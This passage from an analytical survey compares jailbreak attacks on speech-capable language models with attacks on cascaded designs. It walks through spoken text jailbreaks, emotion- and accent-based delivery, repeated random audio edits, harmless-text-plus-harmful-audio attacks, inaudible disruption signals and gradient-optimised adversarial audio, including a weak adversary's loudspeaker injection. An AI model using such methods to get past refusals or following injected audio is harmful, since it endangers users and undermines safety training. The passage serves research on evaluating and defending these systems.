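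Suppose $\delta$ is 0.02 and a set of jailbreaks works 60% of the time when typed. The square root of $\delta/2$ is 0.1, so the spoken versions must work between 50% and 70% of the time. At $\delta = 2$, which Chen, Yu and colleagues call the "curse line", the permitted difference reaches 100 percentage points and the bound no longer rules out any success rate. For jailbreaks that work 60% of the time in text, the theorem stops guaranteeing any success in speech sooner, once $\delta$ reaches 0.72.

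They treat a cascade as the extreme case in which $\delta$ is zero and transfer is certain, because its backbone receives text either way. This assumes that the transcript matches the original text. When it doesn't, the attack can weaken, as GCG did on FunAudioLLM, where it fell from 49% to 15%.

The theorem also gives an upper bound on unsafe answers to spoken requests. If a model answers 2% of typed harmful requests unsafely and $\delta$ is 0.02, it will answer at most 12% of the spoken versions unsafely. A close match between speech and text therefore carries over refusals as well as weaknesses. Neither guarantee covers audio that an attacker has altered to push the model into states that no written text would produce.

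### How close speech and text are

To estimate $\delta$, the team trained a classifier to tell whether an internal state came from speech or text. The more confidently it can tell them apart, the larger the divergence. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimate was 0.02 for PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, and 0.22 for AutoDAN-Turbo, in which a language model invents and refines its own strategies. It was 3.33 for ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a task such as code completion.

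The measured results fit these estimates. The team scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how specifically and convincingly an answer complies with a harmful request. The theorem's proof applies to such a score as well as to a probability. PAP fell from 0.84 in text to 0.75 in speech, within the permitted drop of 0.10, and AutoDAN-Turbo fell from 0.88 to 0.63, within the permitted 0.33. ReNeLLM, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, fell from 0.62 to 0.36. ReNeLLM depends on symbols and line breaks that a synthesiser drops or reads out as words, so it would probably also be less effective against a cascade.

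But the estimates are less reliable than the theorem. Before training the classifier, the team compressed the internal states to 15 dimensions to keep the estimate stable. Discarding dimensions can reduce the true divergence but never increase it, so the divergence between the full states could be far above 0.02, and even above the curse line. The experiment shows that similar states and successful transfer occurred together, but not that the similarity guaranteed the transfer.

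The theorem also concerns averages over many prompts. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) traces four questions that a model had earlier answered correctly from text but wrongly from speech. For one of them, the final probability of the correct answer was 0.90 from text and 0.22 from speech. For another, it was 0.35 from text and 0.90 from speech. An attacker who can choose prompts can exploit such differences even when the averages agree.

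### Spoken text attacks against attacks made for audio

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on five models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. Plain requests scored 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. Averaged over the models, the PAP attack scored 0.82 typed and 0.70 spoken, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.87 and 0.61, and ReNeLLM 0.71 and 0.45. The attacks were less effective when read aloud, but the drop was far smaller than in the experiment with the older models.

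The best two attacks designed for audio each scored 0.62. One spells out a harmful word letter by letter in the recording, and the other spreads the request over a spoken dialogue. Two others, which edit the speech or wrap the request in a short story, scored 0.23 and 0.24. Spoken PAP was the strongest audio attack on four of the five models.

This ranking partly reflects how many attempts each attack was allowed. PAP could generate up to 25 versions of a request, while the speech-editing attack had ten and the story attack three. The comparison also left out adversarial audio, because the team assumed an attacker without access to the model's parameters. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a different order for ten open models. Spoken attacks that change the wording succeeded 16.5% to 37.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for searching over many acoustic versions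 of a request.

InteractiveOmni was the exception. Spoken PAP scored only 0.35 on it, compared with 0.83 for typed PAP, and its estimated divergences were all above 3. Based on a search for refusal phrases, the model refused only 4% of the spoken PAP prompts, but its answers contained little harmful content. As with the older models, the low score probably reflects poor understanding of the spoken prompt more than a working safeguard. The dialogue attack still reached 0.69 on this model.

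The team also considered products that accept only speech, where an attacker can't refine a prompt by typing. They took prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other four models. Spoken PAP averaged 0.71 and AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58, compared with 0.21 for the speech-editing attack and 0.27 for the story attack. The comparison favours the transferred prompts because they had already succeeded once, while the other two attacks were tested on all 100 requests. The results still show that an attacker can prepare a recording on one model and use it on another.

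### Twelve models and eight attacks

In *JALMBench* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Peng, Liu and colleagues tested old and newer models with the same attacks, which makes their benchmark the best available link between the two studies. It covers twelve end-to-end models, 246 harmful requests, four text attacks read aloud and four attacks they class as made for audio. GPT-4o graded each answer on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counted as a success. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 177 of 180 sampled cases.

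Plain harmful requests succeeded 17.0% of the time in text and 21.5% in speech. The table shows attack success rates in percent for five of the models, first typed and then spoken.

| Model | Plain request | ICA | DeepInception | DAN | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 → 20.7 | 33.1 → 0.0 | 73.6 → 13.8 | 69.9 → 1.2 | 89.4 → 93.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 → 7.3 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 28.9 | 27.6 → 26.0 | 86.6 → 93.5 |
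| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 → 58.9 | 0.0 → 93.1 | 10.6 → 35.4 | 25.2 → 11.4 | 94.3 → 94.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 → 3.3 | 0.0 → 3.7 | 2.0 → 24.8 | 0.8 → 5.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1 → 5.7 | 0.0 → 66.3 | 15.0 → 31.7 | 12.2 → 72.4 | 77.6 → 83.7 |

On SpeechGPT, the long templates became far less effective when spoken, much as Chen, Song and colleagues had found. PAP, whose prompts are much shorter, was no less effective in speech. On the two commercial models, every attack in the table worked better in speech than in writing.

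Varying the number of examples in ICA gives a rough test of the effect of length. Its average success rate in speech fell from 30.9% with one example to 18.9% with two and 10.6% with three. The recordings with three examples lasted five and a half minutes on average, which was too long for many of the models. Some models did not follow this pattern. With three examples, the attack still succeeded against Freeze-Omni 54.1% of the time, and it succeeded against Gemini only with two.

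PAP scored high partly because Peng and colleagues generated 40 versions of each request and counted a success if any worked. A successful PAP attack took about 13 attempts on average. The attacks that edit the sound averaged 54.2% with 18 versions of each request and 88.9% with 600, so much of the ranking again depends on the number of attempts.

The strongest attack, at 96.2%, was a version of AdvWave, which Peng and colleagues class as made for audio. In this version, another language model rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds and a synthesiser reads out the result. It is therefore a spoken text attack, and classing it as one supports the ranking in *The Alignment Curse*. The original version of AdvWave, which optimises the sound using the model's parameters, averaged 81.2% on the three models tested.

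The voice made little difference. The average success rate for plain requests stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% across synthesisers, male and female voices, four English accents and six human readers, so synthetic speech seems a fair substitute for recorded speech in this kind of test. Translating the requests into nine other languages lowered the rate to between 6.5% and 18.9%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in those languages, which again would mean that the lower rates reflect poor comprehension rather than greater safety.

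The benchmark also includes three defences that add a warning to the prompt and two that filter the model's answers. Averaged over plain requests and all eight attacks, the success rate fell from 53.7% to 34.1% with the best warning and to 35.7% with the best filter. The warning also reduced accuracy on harmless spoken questions by up to 6.3 points, while the filters had little effect on it.

### When safety training carries over

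Most open models learn to refuse from written examples, so their behaviour in speech shows how far that training transfers. Results for plain requests are mixed, but newer models do better. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), most models were less safe with spoken instructions than with written ones. SALMONN-7B's non-refusal rate rose by 67% in speech but its rate of unsafe answers rose by only 4.5%, which suggests that many of the extra answers were harmless. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on matching text and speech in English and Chinese, and they refused harmful requests about equally often in text and speech. Multi-turn jailbreaks weakened refusals in both forms, and the models often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech.

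Peng and colleagues attribute the differences between models largely to architecture. They projected the internal states of three models onto a two-dimensional map. In LLaMA-Omni, which uses continuous features, harmless and harmful requests were well separated when written but fell into a single cluster when spoken. This fits the rise in its attack success rate from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in speech, shown in the table. In GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens and was trained on interleaved speech and text, the spoken and written requests overlapped, and the success rates were 18.7% in text and 19.5% in speech. Peng and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens with interleaved training are the most promising route to robust models.

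The paper's figures support this only weakly. Elsewhere it gives 26.4% for GLM-4-Voice on the same spoken requests, which would make the gap almost eight points. The other two models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, had gaps of 9 and 29 points, both with fewer successes in speech. Spirit LM also mixes speech and text in one sequence. Of the seven open models with continuous features, five had gaps below four points, including Qwen2-Audio at 0.4.

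Training seems to matter more. LLaMA-Omni and DiVA use the same version of Whisper's encoder and closely related Llama backbones with eight billion parameters, yet plain spoken requests succeeded 58.9% of the time on LLaMA-Omni and 7.7% on DiVA. DiVA's developers used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour, to align speech with text. Billa similarly named training objectives, rather than architecture, as the bottleneck for tone of voice.

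A model that refuses plain requests about equally often in text and speech may still be more vulnerable to jailbreaks in one than in the other. Freeze-Omni's developers added speech without changing its backbone, and plain requests succeeded 9.8% of the time in text and 13.0% in speech. The ICA jailbreak never worked on it in text but worked 98.4% of the time in speech.

Further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, depending on the model and on whether the data is spoken or written. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training Audio Flamingo 3 on harmless spoken questions raised its jailbreak success rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on transcripts of the same questions lowered it to 2.1%. With Qwen2.5-Omni, training on the transcripts weakened refusals more on average. The paper attributes the difference to Audio Flamingo 3's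 adapter, which places audio far from the region where the backbone learned to refuse, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps audio close to that region. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only two models.

### Do newer models explain the disagreement?

Newer models explain part of the variation in how well text jailbreaks work when spoken. ReNeLLM's success rate fell only from 0.88 in text to 0.74 in speech on Qwen3-Omni, but from 0.57 to 0.24 on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni. Spoken DAN prompts almost never worked on SpeechGPT but worked 72.4% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash. More capable models can follow longer and more complicated speech, including attacks.

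A model's age does not fully explain the results. Spoken attacks transferred poorly to InteractiveOmni, even though its technical report appeared a month after Qwen3-Omni's. PAP worked in speech on SpeechGPT and Qwen2-Audio, two of the models on which Chen, Song and colleagues had seen spoken attacks fail. The two studies used different text attacks, and even attacks with the same name can differ. On Qwen2-Audio, DAN's success rate fell from 100% in text to 0% in speech in one experiment, but only from 27.6% to 26.0% in JALMBench, which used a single template chosen at random from more than 1,400.

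The most likely explanation is that a spoken text attack works when the model can take in the whole prompt and the prompt doesn't depend on anything that speech loses. Short persuasive prompts meet both conditions on older models, and long templates increasingly meet them on newer ones. Comparing cascaded and end-to-end models built on the same backbone would test this directly, but JALMBench contains no cascade, *The Alignment Curse* treats cascades only in theory, and FunAudioLLM doesn't share a backbone with the models it is compared with. If this explanation is right, the resistance of early end-to-end models was a side effect of poor speech understanding, and developers remove that resistance whenever they improve speech understanding without also training the model to refuse.

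## Jailbreaks carried by tone, accent and background sound

Some jailbreaks depend on things a transcript leaves out, such as an angry voice, an accent, a change of speed or background noise. Models learn to refuse mostly from written examples, which contain no such variation, so a model may refuse a request in one voice and answer it in another. A cascade's backbone receives only the transcript, so it cannot react to the difference if both recordings produce the same one. Considering what transcript a cascade would have produced therefore shows how much of an attack depends on sound. Many experiments change both the words and the sound, so only part of the effect would disappear in a cascade.

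### Emotional and authoritative delivery

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* contains the cleanest test of tone. The researchers took 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and synthesised each one in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities, keeping the words and speaker the same. They included a recording only if at least three listeners agreed on the emotion and its strength. The final set has 8,320 recordings. GPT-4o then judged whether each of the models' answers was unsafe.

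Tone hardly affected some models. Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers to between 0.1% and 0.4% of requests whatever the emotion, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to between 2.8% and 4.8%. MiniCPM-o 2.6's rate rose from 3.3% (17 of 520 requests) for a neutral voice to 16.9% (88 requests) for the strongest anger, while SALMONN-7B's fell from 34.2% for a neutral voice to 21.7% for a fearful one. No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, so an attacker would have to find the most effective one for each model by trial. The paper concludes that medium intensity often carries the greatest risk, but this was true of only five of the ten models, and some of the differences amounted to a few requests.

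In a cascade, the language model would have received the same text each time, provided the recogniser transcribed angry speech correctly. MiniCPM-o's extra unsafe answers therefore result from its backbone receiving the speaker's voice as well as the words.

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher success rate, 98.26% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but most of that success comes from the wording of the prompts. The main experiment tested DeepInception, the attack that wraps a request in layers of fiction, on three end-to-end models. The prompts were given in writing, in a neutral synthetic voice, and in five speaking styles drawn from psychological research on persuasion, including authoritative, warm and urgent delivery. The table shows average success rates in percent over three sets of harmful requests.

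| Model | Written | Neutral voice | Five styles, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 42.5 | 48.1 | 53.6 to 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 | 87.3 | 84.8 to 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.5 | 61.5 | 74.4 to 76.6 |

Only the comparison between the neutral voice and the styled ones isolates the effect of delivery. Yu and colleagues report that styled voices raise the attack success rate by 10 to 20 points, but their figures give an average gain of about 7 points, with 7 for GPT-4o Realtime, none for Gemini and 14 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Even the gain for Qwen2.5-Omni is doubtful. The paper gives the neutral voice's success rate on AdvBench as 56.2% in one place and 80.3% in another, and the second figure would cut the best style's advantage from 28 points to 4. The model also refused in only 13.1% of failed attacks. In the rest it stopped too early or repeated itself, so a style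 that raised the success rate may just have been easier for the model to process.

The 98.26% comes from a second experiment, in which another language model rewrote each request over 30 rounds and the team carried the best-scoring voice style forward. The same procedure with an ordinary voice reached 89.61%, so the styles added about nine points. Without any fiction or rewriting, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini, or about two and four more successful requests out of 300.

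The results were similar when people read twenty requests aloud. An authoritative reading succeeded on two more requests than a plain one on each of the two models tested. Delivery seems to help prompts that already work fairly often but to have very little effect on others. A cascade would remove the effect of delivery but still receive the story, which also worked in writing on GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini.

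### Accent and language

An accent changes how speech sounds but not its words, while translation changes both. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, studied the two together and added effects such as echo, reverberation and whispering. The largest increase they report in success rate was 57.25 percentage points, for Kenyan-accented speech with reverberation played to the model MERaLiON. Because this figure includes the reverberation, it does not measure the effect of the accent alone. They also found that multilingual attacks in audio succeeded 3.1 times as often as attacks in text.

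In JALMBench, by contrast, accents made little difference and translation lowered the success rate. One possible explanation for both results is that language matters most when a model understands a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to recognise it as harmful. A model that understands less can't answer the request, and refusals carry over when it understands more. Neither study tested this directly.

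When a request is spoken with an accent, a cascade's recogniser either transcribes it correctly, and the attack has no effect, or makes mistakes that usually spoil the request. When the request is translated, a multilingual recogniser transcribes it in the new language, and the outcome depends on how well the backbone refuses in that language. Higher attack success is therefore evidence against end-to-end designs in particular when it comes from accent, but not when it comes from translation. Weaker refusals for accented speech also raise a question of fairness, because the model then protects some of its ordinary users less than others.

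### Simple edits and repeated tries

A single change of pitch or volume rarely gets past a model's refusals, but Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that random combinations of such changes often do if an attacker keeps trying. They had people read out 159 harmful requests, then altered the speed, pitch and volume and added background noise, music and speech, trying up to 7,200 versions of each request. They checked the apparent successes by hand and found that the attack had worked on 59% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% for GPT-4o Realtime and 87% for DiVA.

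These figures count a request as broken if any version of it works. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at 2% and $N$ at 100, this is about 87%. A model that looks safe when a tester asks once can therefore fail against almost anyone who keeps trying. But real tries are not independent, because some requests are less likely to succeed than others. If half the requests succeed on 4% of tries and the other half never succeed, the average success rate for one try is still 2%, but with 100 tries per request only about 49% of requests will succeed at least once.

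Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of tries roughly according to a power law,

$$-\log(\text{attack success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Every tenfold increase in tries shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. If that factor is one half, a success rate of 10% rises to 32% and then to 56%. From the first 1,000 tries, the team predicted the audio results at 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 points, so a developer can estimate the risk from a determined attacker without running the whole attack.

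Some of this success comes from repeated attempts, since these models choose their words partly at random. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the edits, the team also submitted the unedited recordings 500 times. With the same number of tries, the edited versions drew harmful answers to 3 times as many requests on GPT-4o Realtime and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the edits do not produce a recording that works reliably, as successful clips drew a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average when replayed.

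In a cascade, the speech recogniser would turn many of the edited versions into the same transcript, so the backbone would mostly receive the same request repeatedly. Heavier edits would cause transcription errors, which would vary the text somewhat. Hughes and colleagues got every text model they tested to comply with at least half the requests by scrambling characters and changing capitals over 10,000 tries. A cascade would probably resist the audio attack better than an end-to-end model with the same backbone, but it is unlikely to be immune.

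### Ten models under one protocol

Studies of these attacks use different models, requests and graders, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* tests several attacks on the same ten open models, with the same 100 requests and grader. Two of the attacks use 20 versions of each request. One changes the tempo or pitch of an English recording, adds noise or echo, or compresses it. The other synthesises the request with different combinations of language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. The table compares these two attacks with a plain spoken request and a single spoken role-play prompt, in percent.

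| Model | Plain request | Role-play, one try | 20 edited versions | 20 voices and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 7.1 | 37.6 | 22.3 | 45.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 5 | 62 | 55 |
| Voxtral Small | 19 | 86 | 40 | 66 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2 | 20 | 13 | 53 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 45 | 1 | 24 |

The edited versions isolate the effect of sound well. When the researchers ran Whisper on a sample of them, it got only 1.9% of the words wrong, so a cascade would have received almost the same text all 20 times. The models also always chose the most likely next token, so repeating an identical clip should have produced the same answer. The edits raised the success rate from 22% to 62% on Audio Flamingo 3, but only from 0% to 1% on Qwen3-Omni. Some end-to-end models are therefore seriously vulnerable to simple edits, but the design does not make this inevitable.

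The average also shows that the versions' successes were far from independent. If each version had succeeded independently at the plain request's rate of 7.1%, 20 versions would have broken 77% of requests instead of 22.3%.

The attack that varies the voice has the highest average, 45.8%, and the paper takes this as evidence that different ways of speaking the same request can change a model's behaviour. But only 283 of the attack's 2,000 recordings are in English, and the rest are translations. Whisper transcribed these with mean error rates below 6% in eight of the nine other languages, so a cascade would have received most of them nearly intact. The average therefore doesn't separate the effects of accent, emotion and age from the effect of changing the language.

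The same attack took about 75 seconds of processing per request, compared with 12 for the role-play prompt, so changing the words is faster for an attacker.

### Harmless text with harmful audio

Many systems let a user type a question about a recording. A filter that reads only the question may miss an attack whose dangerous part is in the audio. *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such attacks. A language model writes an innocent-looking question and a description of a recording, and other software turns the description into speech or into a sound effect such as an explosion. If the attempt fails, a judge's feedback guides the next one, for up to 30 rounds.

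An attempt counts as a success only if Llama Guard 3, a guard model for text, classifies the question alone as safe, the target model correctly identifies what is in the recording, and its answer is harmful, usable and based on that content. Over the 520 AdvBench requests, the search succeeded for 87.9% on Audio Flamingo 3, 71.5% on Qwen2-Audio, 68.1% on MiMo-Audio and 75.4% on OpenAI's GPT-Audio. Without revision, the rate on the three open models was between 23% and 30%, so repeated attempts again account for much of the result. Pairs found on one model and replayed on another succeeded between 37% and 68% of the time.

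One experiment comes closer to isolating the role of the sound by keeping the question and the description fixed and synthesising the sound effect up to 16 times. The success rate rose from 70% to 95% on Audio Flamingo 3 and from 49% to 85% on MiMo-Audio. Two clips with the same description can therefore have different effects, though part of the rise comes from having more tries.

A cascade's response would depend on whether the recording contains speech, but *ARENA* does not report its main results separately for speech and sound effects. A recogniser would transcribe any speech, and a text filter could then check the transcript along with the question, though the backbone might still comply. If the recording contained only a sound effect, the transcript would be empty and the question would refer to something missing from the text, so the attack would probably fail.

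It is also unclear how much these attacks depend on the audio. The revisions change both the question and the recording, and the team did not test the final questions alone. A question that passes Llama Guard 3 could still draw an unsafe answer from the target model, even without the recording.

*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SACRED-Bench, a test set with three parts. In the first, two speakers discuss something dangerous, and a harmless typed question refers to their conversation. In the second, harmless speech partly covers a harmful instruction. In the third, harmless speech plays over sounds taken from sexual, violent or criminal videos.

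The paper reports an attack success rate for all three parts, but the rate covers two different failures. In the conversations, an attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer. In the other two parts, the researchers asked the model whether a recording was suitable to play, for instance to a small child, and counted a success when the model approved it. In those cases the model missed harmful content but did not help anyone do harm. The headline figure of 66.75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro averages both kinds of failure.

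| Model | Conversation: harmful answer | Overlapping speech: approved | Background sound: approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 37.3 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 73.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.8 | 49.3 | 93.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 61.4 | 69.0 | 87.2 |

The wording alone may explain the conversation results. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, a direct harmful request succeeded 58.0% of the time in writing, harmful speech 65.0%, and the conversation with its typed question 78.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the combination of harmless text and harmful audio, but turning a request into a conversation also changes its wording. They needed to compare this result with a transcript of the same conversation followed by the same question, which is also what a cascade would receive.

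With overlapping speech, a recogniser might transcribe only the louder voice, so the harmful words would never reach the backbone. End-to-end models can fail even when they make out the words. In 93% of the overlapping-speech recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro either described both voices or declined to describe one for safety reasons, yet it approved 37.3% of them.

A cascade would do worst on background sound, because it would receive only a transcript of the harmless speech and have no reason to object to any of the recordings. An end-to-end model also receives the background sound, but these models made almost no use of it. Qwen2-Audio approved every recording in this part and 98.75% of a harmless control set, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

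### Inaudible sound that stops a model working

Sound can also disable a model without making it say anything harmful. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a signal below the range of human hearing to recordings of speech, music and everyday sounds. They designed the signal using Qwen2.5-Omni and applied it unchanged to six models. Listeners rated its audibility at 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.17 for clean recordings.

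The largest effect was on StepAudio2 Mini, whose accuracy at naming a speaker's emotion fell from 75% to 8%. On general questions about audio, the six models' accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points. Ordinary audible noise reduced accuracy about as much, so the new finding is that a user might not notice the cause. The experiments included no harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues simulated the signal as it would arrive at the microphone instead of playing it through a loudspeaker, so how well it would work in a room is unknown.

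A cascade has no obvious protection against this, because its recogniser receives the same waveform. The six models also made more errors when transcribing speech.

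## Audio optimised against the model

An attacker who randomly changes a recording's pitch or background noise can only find a version that gets past a model's refusals by chance. An attacker with an end-to-end model's parameters can instead calculate how to change the recording. This is the strongest technical argument that end-to-end designs add risk, because the transcript in a cascaded design blocks that calculation.

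### From the reply back to the waveform

In a model with continuous features, such as Qwen2-Audio, every step from the waveform to the reply is smooth arithmetic, so a slightly different sound produces slightly different probabilities for the next word. The attacker chooses the opening words of a compliant answer, $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and searches for a change $\delta$ to the recording $a$ that makes them likely:

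$$\min_{\delta} L(a+\delta), \qquad L(a+\delta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid a+\delta,\; y_{<i})$$

Many attacks limit the size of the perturbation $\delta$ so that the recording sounds much the same. Attackers usually need to target only the opening of a compliant reply, because a model that has started to agree tends to continue. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Tokens Suffice* that safety training can work mainly by shaping the first few words of a reply.

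If $v$ stands for the audio vectors that reach the backbone, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial a}.$$

The result, called the gradient, has one slope for each measurement in the waveform, so a ten-second recording has 160,000. Each slope shows whether raising or lowering that measurement would make the chosen opening more likely.

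In a cascade, the transcript replaces $v$. A tiny change in the sound almost always leaves the words unchanged, so the second factor is zero, and when a word does change, it changes abruptly. The attacker therefore gets no information about which small change would make a harmful answer more likely.

Discrete audio tokens cause the same difficulty inside an end-to-end model, because the tokeniser replaces each stretch of sound with the nearest entry in its codebook. *AdvWave* (2024) avoids this with a two-phase attack. The attacker first finds a sequence of audio tokens that makes the backbone comply, then adjusts the waveform until the tokeniser produces that sequence. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes a related attack on SpeechGPT, in which the attacker searches for tokens to append to a harmful spoken request and rebuilds the audio from the whole sequence.

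An attacker could attack a cascade in the same two phases, using words instead of audio tokens. But the words would have to get past refusals the backbone learned from text, and a filter could check them. Audio tokens have no written form, and developers often use only text to train models to refuse.

### Can sound do more to a cascade than text can?

He and colleagues argued that it can't. If $R(a)$ is the transcript of a recording, $M$ the backbone and $h$ a score for how harmful a reply is, their claim amounts to

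$$\max_{a}\, h\big(M(R(a))\big) \;\le\; \max_{t}\, h\big(M(t)\big),$$

where $t$ ranges over all possible texts. This must be true if the backbone receives only the transcript, because every transcript is a text.

An attacker can still choose the transcript. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an earlier speech recogniser, using its parameters. They picked ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings and, by adding sound to the recordings, made DeepSpeech produce every one exactly. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, and speech as silence.

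Whisper copes well with ordinary noise but is vulnerable to audio optimised against it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tried to make nine versions of Whisper transcribe 17 recordings as a command to open a malicious website. They succeeded with between 9 and 17 of the recordings, depending on the version.

A user who wants a harmful answer gains little from this, since they could say or type the sentence themselves. A possible exception is a gibberish string like those GCG produces, which loses much of its effect when a synthesiser reads it aloud. Adversarial audio might make a recogniser write the string, but the attack would then be no stronger than it is in text.

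The inequality does not specify how high the limit is, and spoken text jailbreaks almost always worked on the cascade FunAudioLLM. It also does not account for who delivers the text. Someone who hides a sentence in music can add words to a conversation without the user hearing them, which matters for prompt injection.

Sound can also disrupt a cascade without adding words to the transcript. *Muting Whisper* (2024) presents a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper transcribe nothing when it is played before someone speaks. The backbone then produces nothing dangerous, but the user gets no answer, and a monitoring system that relies on the transcript has nothing to check.

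### Strong and weak adversaries

Chen, Song and colleagues found that most text jailbreaks failed on end-to-end models when read aloud. They then used AUDIOJAILBREAK to attack ten such models. They optimised sounds against the eight that use continuous features. The other two use discrete tokens, so the team played them recordings made for the first eight.

The study's strong adversary is a user who controls the whole recording and wants a harmful answer. With a separate recording for each request, at least one of ten tries succeeded for 46% to 100% of requests, depending on the model and the starting sound. LLaMA-Omni was the hardest to attack, at 46% to 64%.

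Starting from harmless speech, music or sound effects worked about as well as starting from a spoken harmful request, because the optimisation steered the model towards a response that opened by naming the harmful topic. The team transcribed the recordings with Whisper and scored the transcripts with OpenAI's moderation tool. Recordings that started from a spoken harmful request scored above 0.7 out of 1, while those that started from music, sound effects or harmless speech scored close to 0. For the low-scoring recordings, a cascade using Whisper would therefore have passed on harmless text or none. This is the clearest evidence that optimised sound can affect an end-to-end model in ways that a transcript of the sound does not show.

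The weak adversary is a third party who can only play a sound after the user has finished speaking, and who doesn't know in advance what the user will say or for how long. This adversary is weak in the sense of having little control over the conversation, but in most of the experiments they still have the model's parameters. The case matters because the user becomes the victim, and the attacker may need only a nearby loudspeaker.

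Such a sound has to work after any request, so the team optimised it over several user requests $u_1,\dots,u_K$ at once:

$$\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L\big(u_i \,\Vert\, (a+\delta)\big),$$

where $\Vert$ means that one sound follows the other. On Qwen-Audio, a sound optimised for one request almost never worked after a different one. With several requests, the team reports success rates of at least 76% on requests that played no part in the optimisation. For the strong adversary, a single change added to new harmful requests succeeded at least 87% of the time.

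When the weak adversary could optimise for a known request, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all eight models. Success meant that the model answered an ordinary question with one fixed, rude refusal, which is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak. Chen, Song and colleagues chose this goal to show that an outsider could stop someone from using their assistant. They acknowledge that making a model produce a fixed sentence is easier than making it explain something dangerous, and that safety training rarely covers this kind of output.

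### Results on newer models

Optimisation also works on models that resist simpler attacks. Simple edits to the sound barely affected Qwen3-Omni, but Fang and colleagues raised the attack success rate on it from 0% to 87% by optimising the sound for each of 100 recordings. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on Qwen2-Audio with 520 requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

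| Model | Plain spoken request | Optimised sound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.8 | 76.7 | Chen, Kim and colleagues |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49 | 71 | Fang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1 | 65 | Fang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 87 | Fang and colleagues |

Results were similar on a second set of 200 requests, where the rate for Qwen3-Omni rose from 4.5% to 76.5%. Qwen3-Omni dates from 2025, so these experiments do not show how well models released in 2026 resist the attack.

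The measured success rate of an attack depends on the grader. Under attack, Qwen2.5-Omni never opened with a refusal, so a search for refusal phrases would have given a success rate of 100%. A language model that judged whether the answers complied with the request gave a rate of 65%.

Fang and colleagues also found that a few moments in a recording matter far more than the rest. On Qwen3-Omni, about 16% of the audio positions accounted for 90% of the gradient's energy. An attack that adjusted only the most influential quarter of positions at each step still succeeded 86% of the time. But when they optimised the whole recording and then removed the changes outside the most influential quarter, the success rate was 1%, so the parts of a finished attack apparently depend on one another.

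### Combining text with sound

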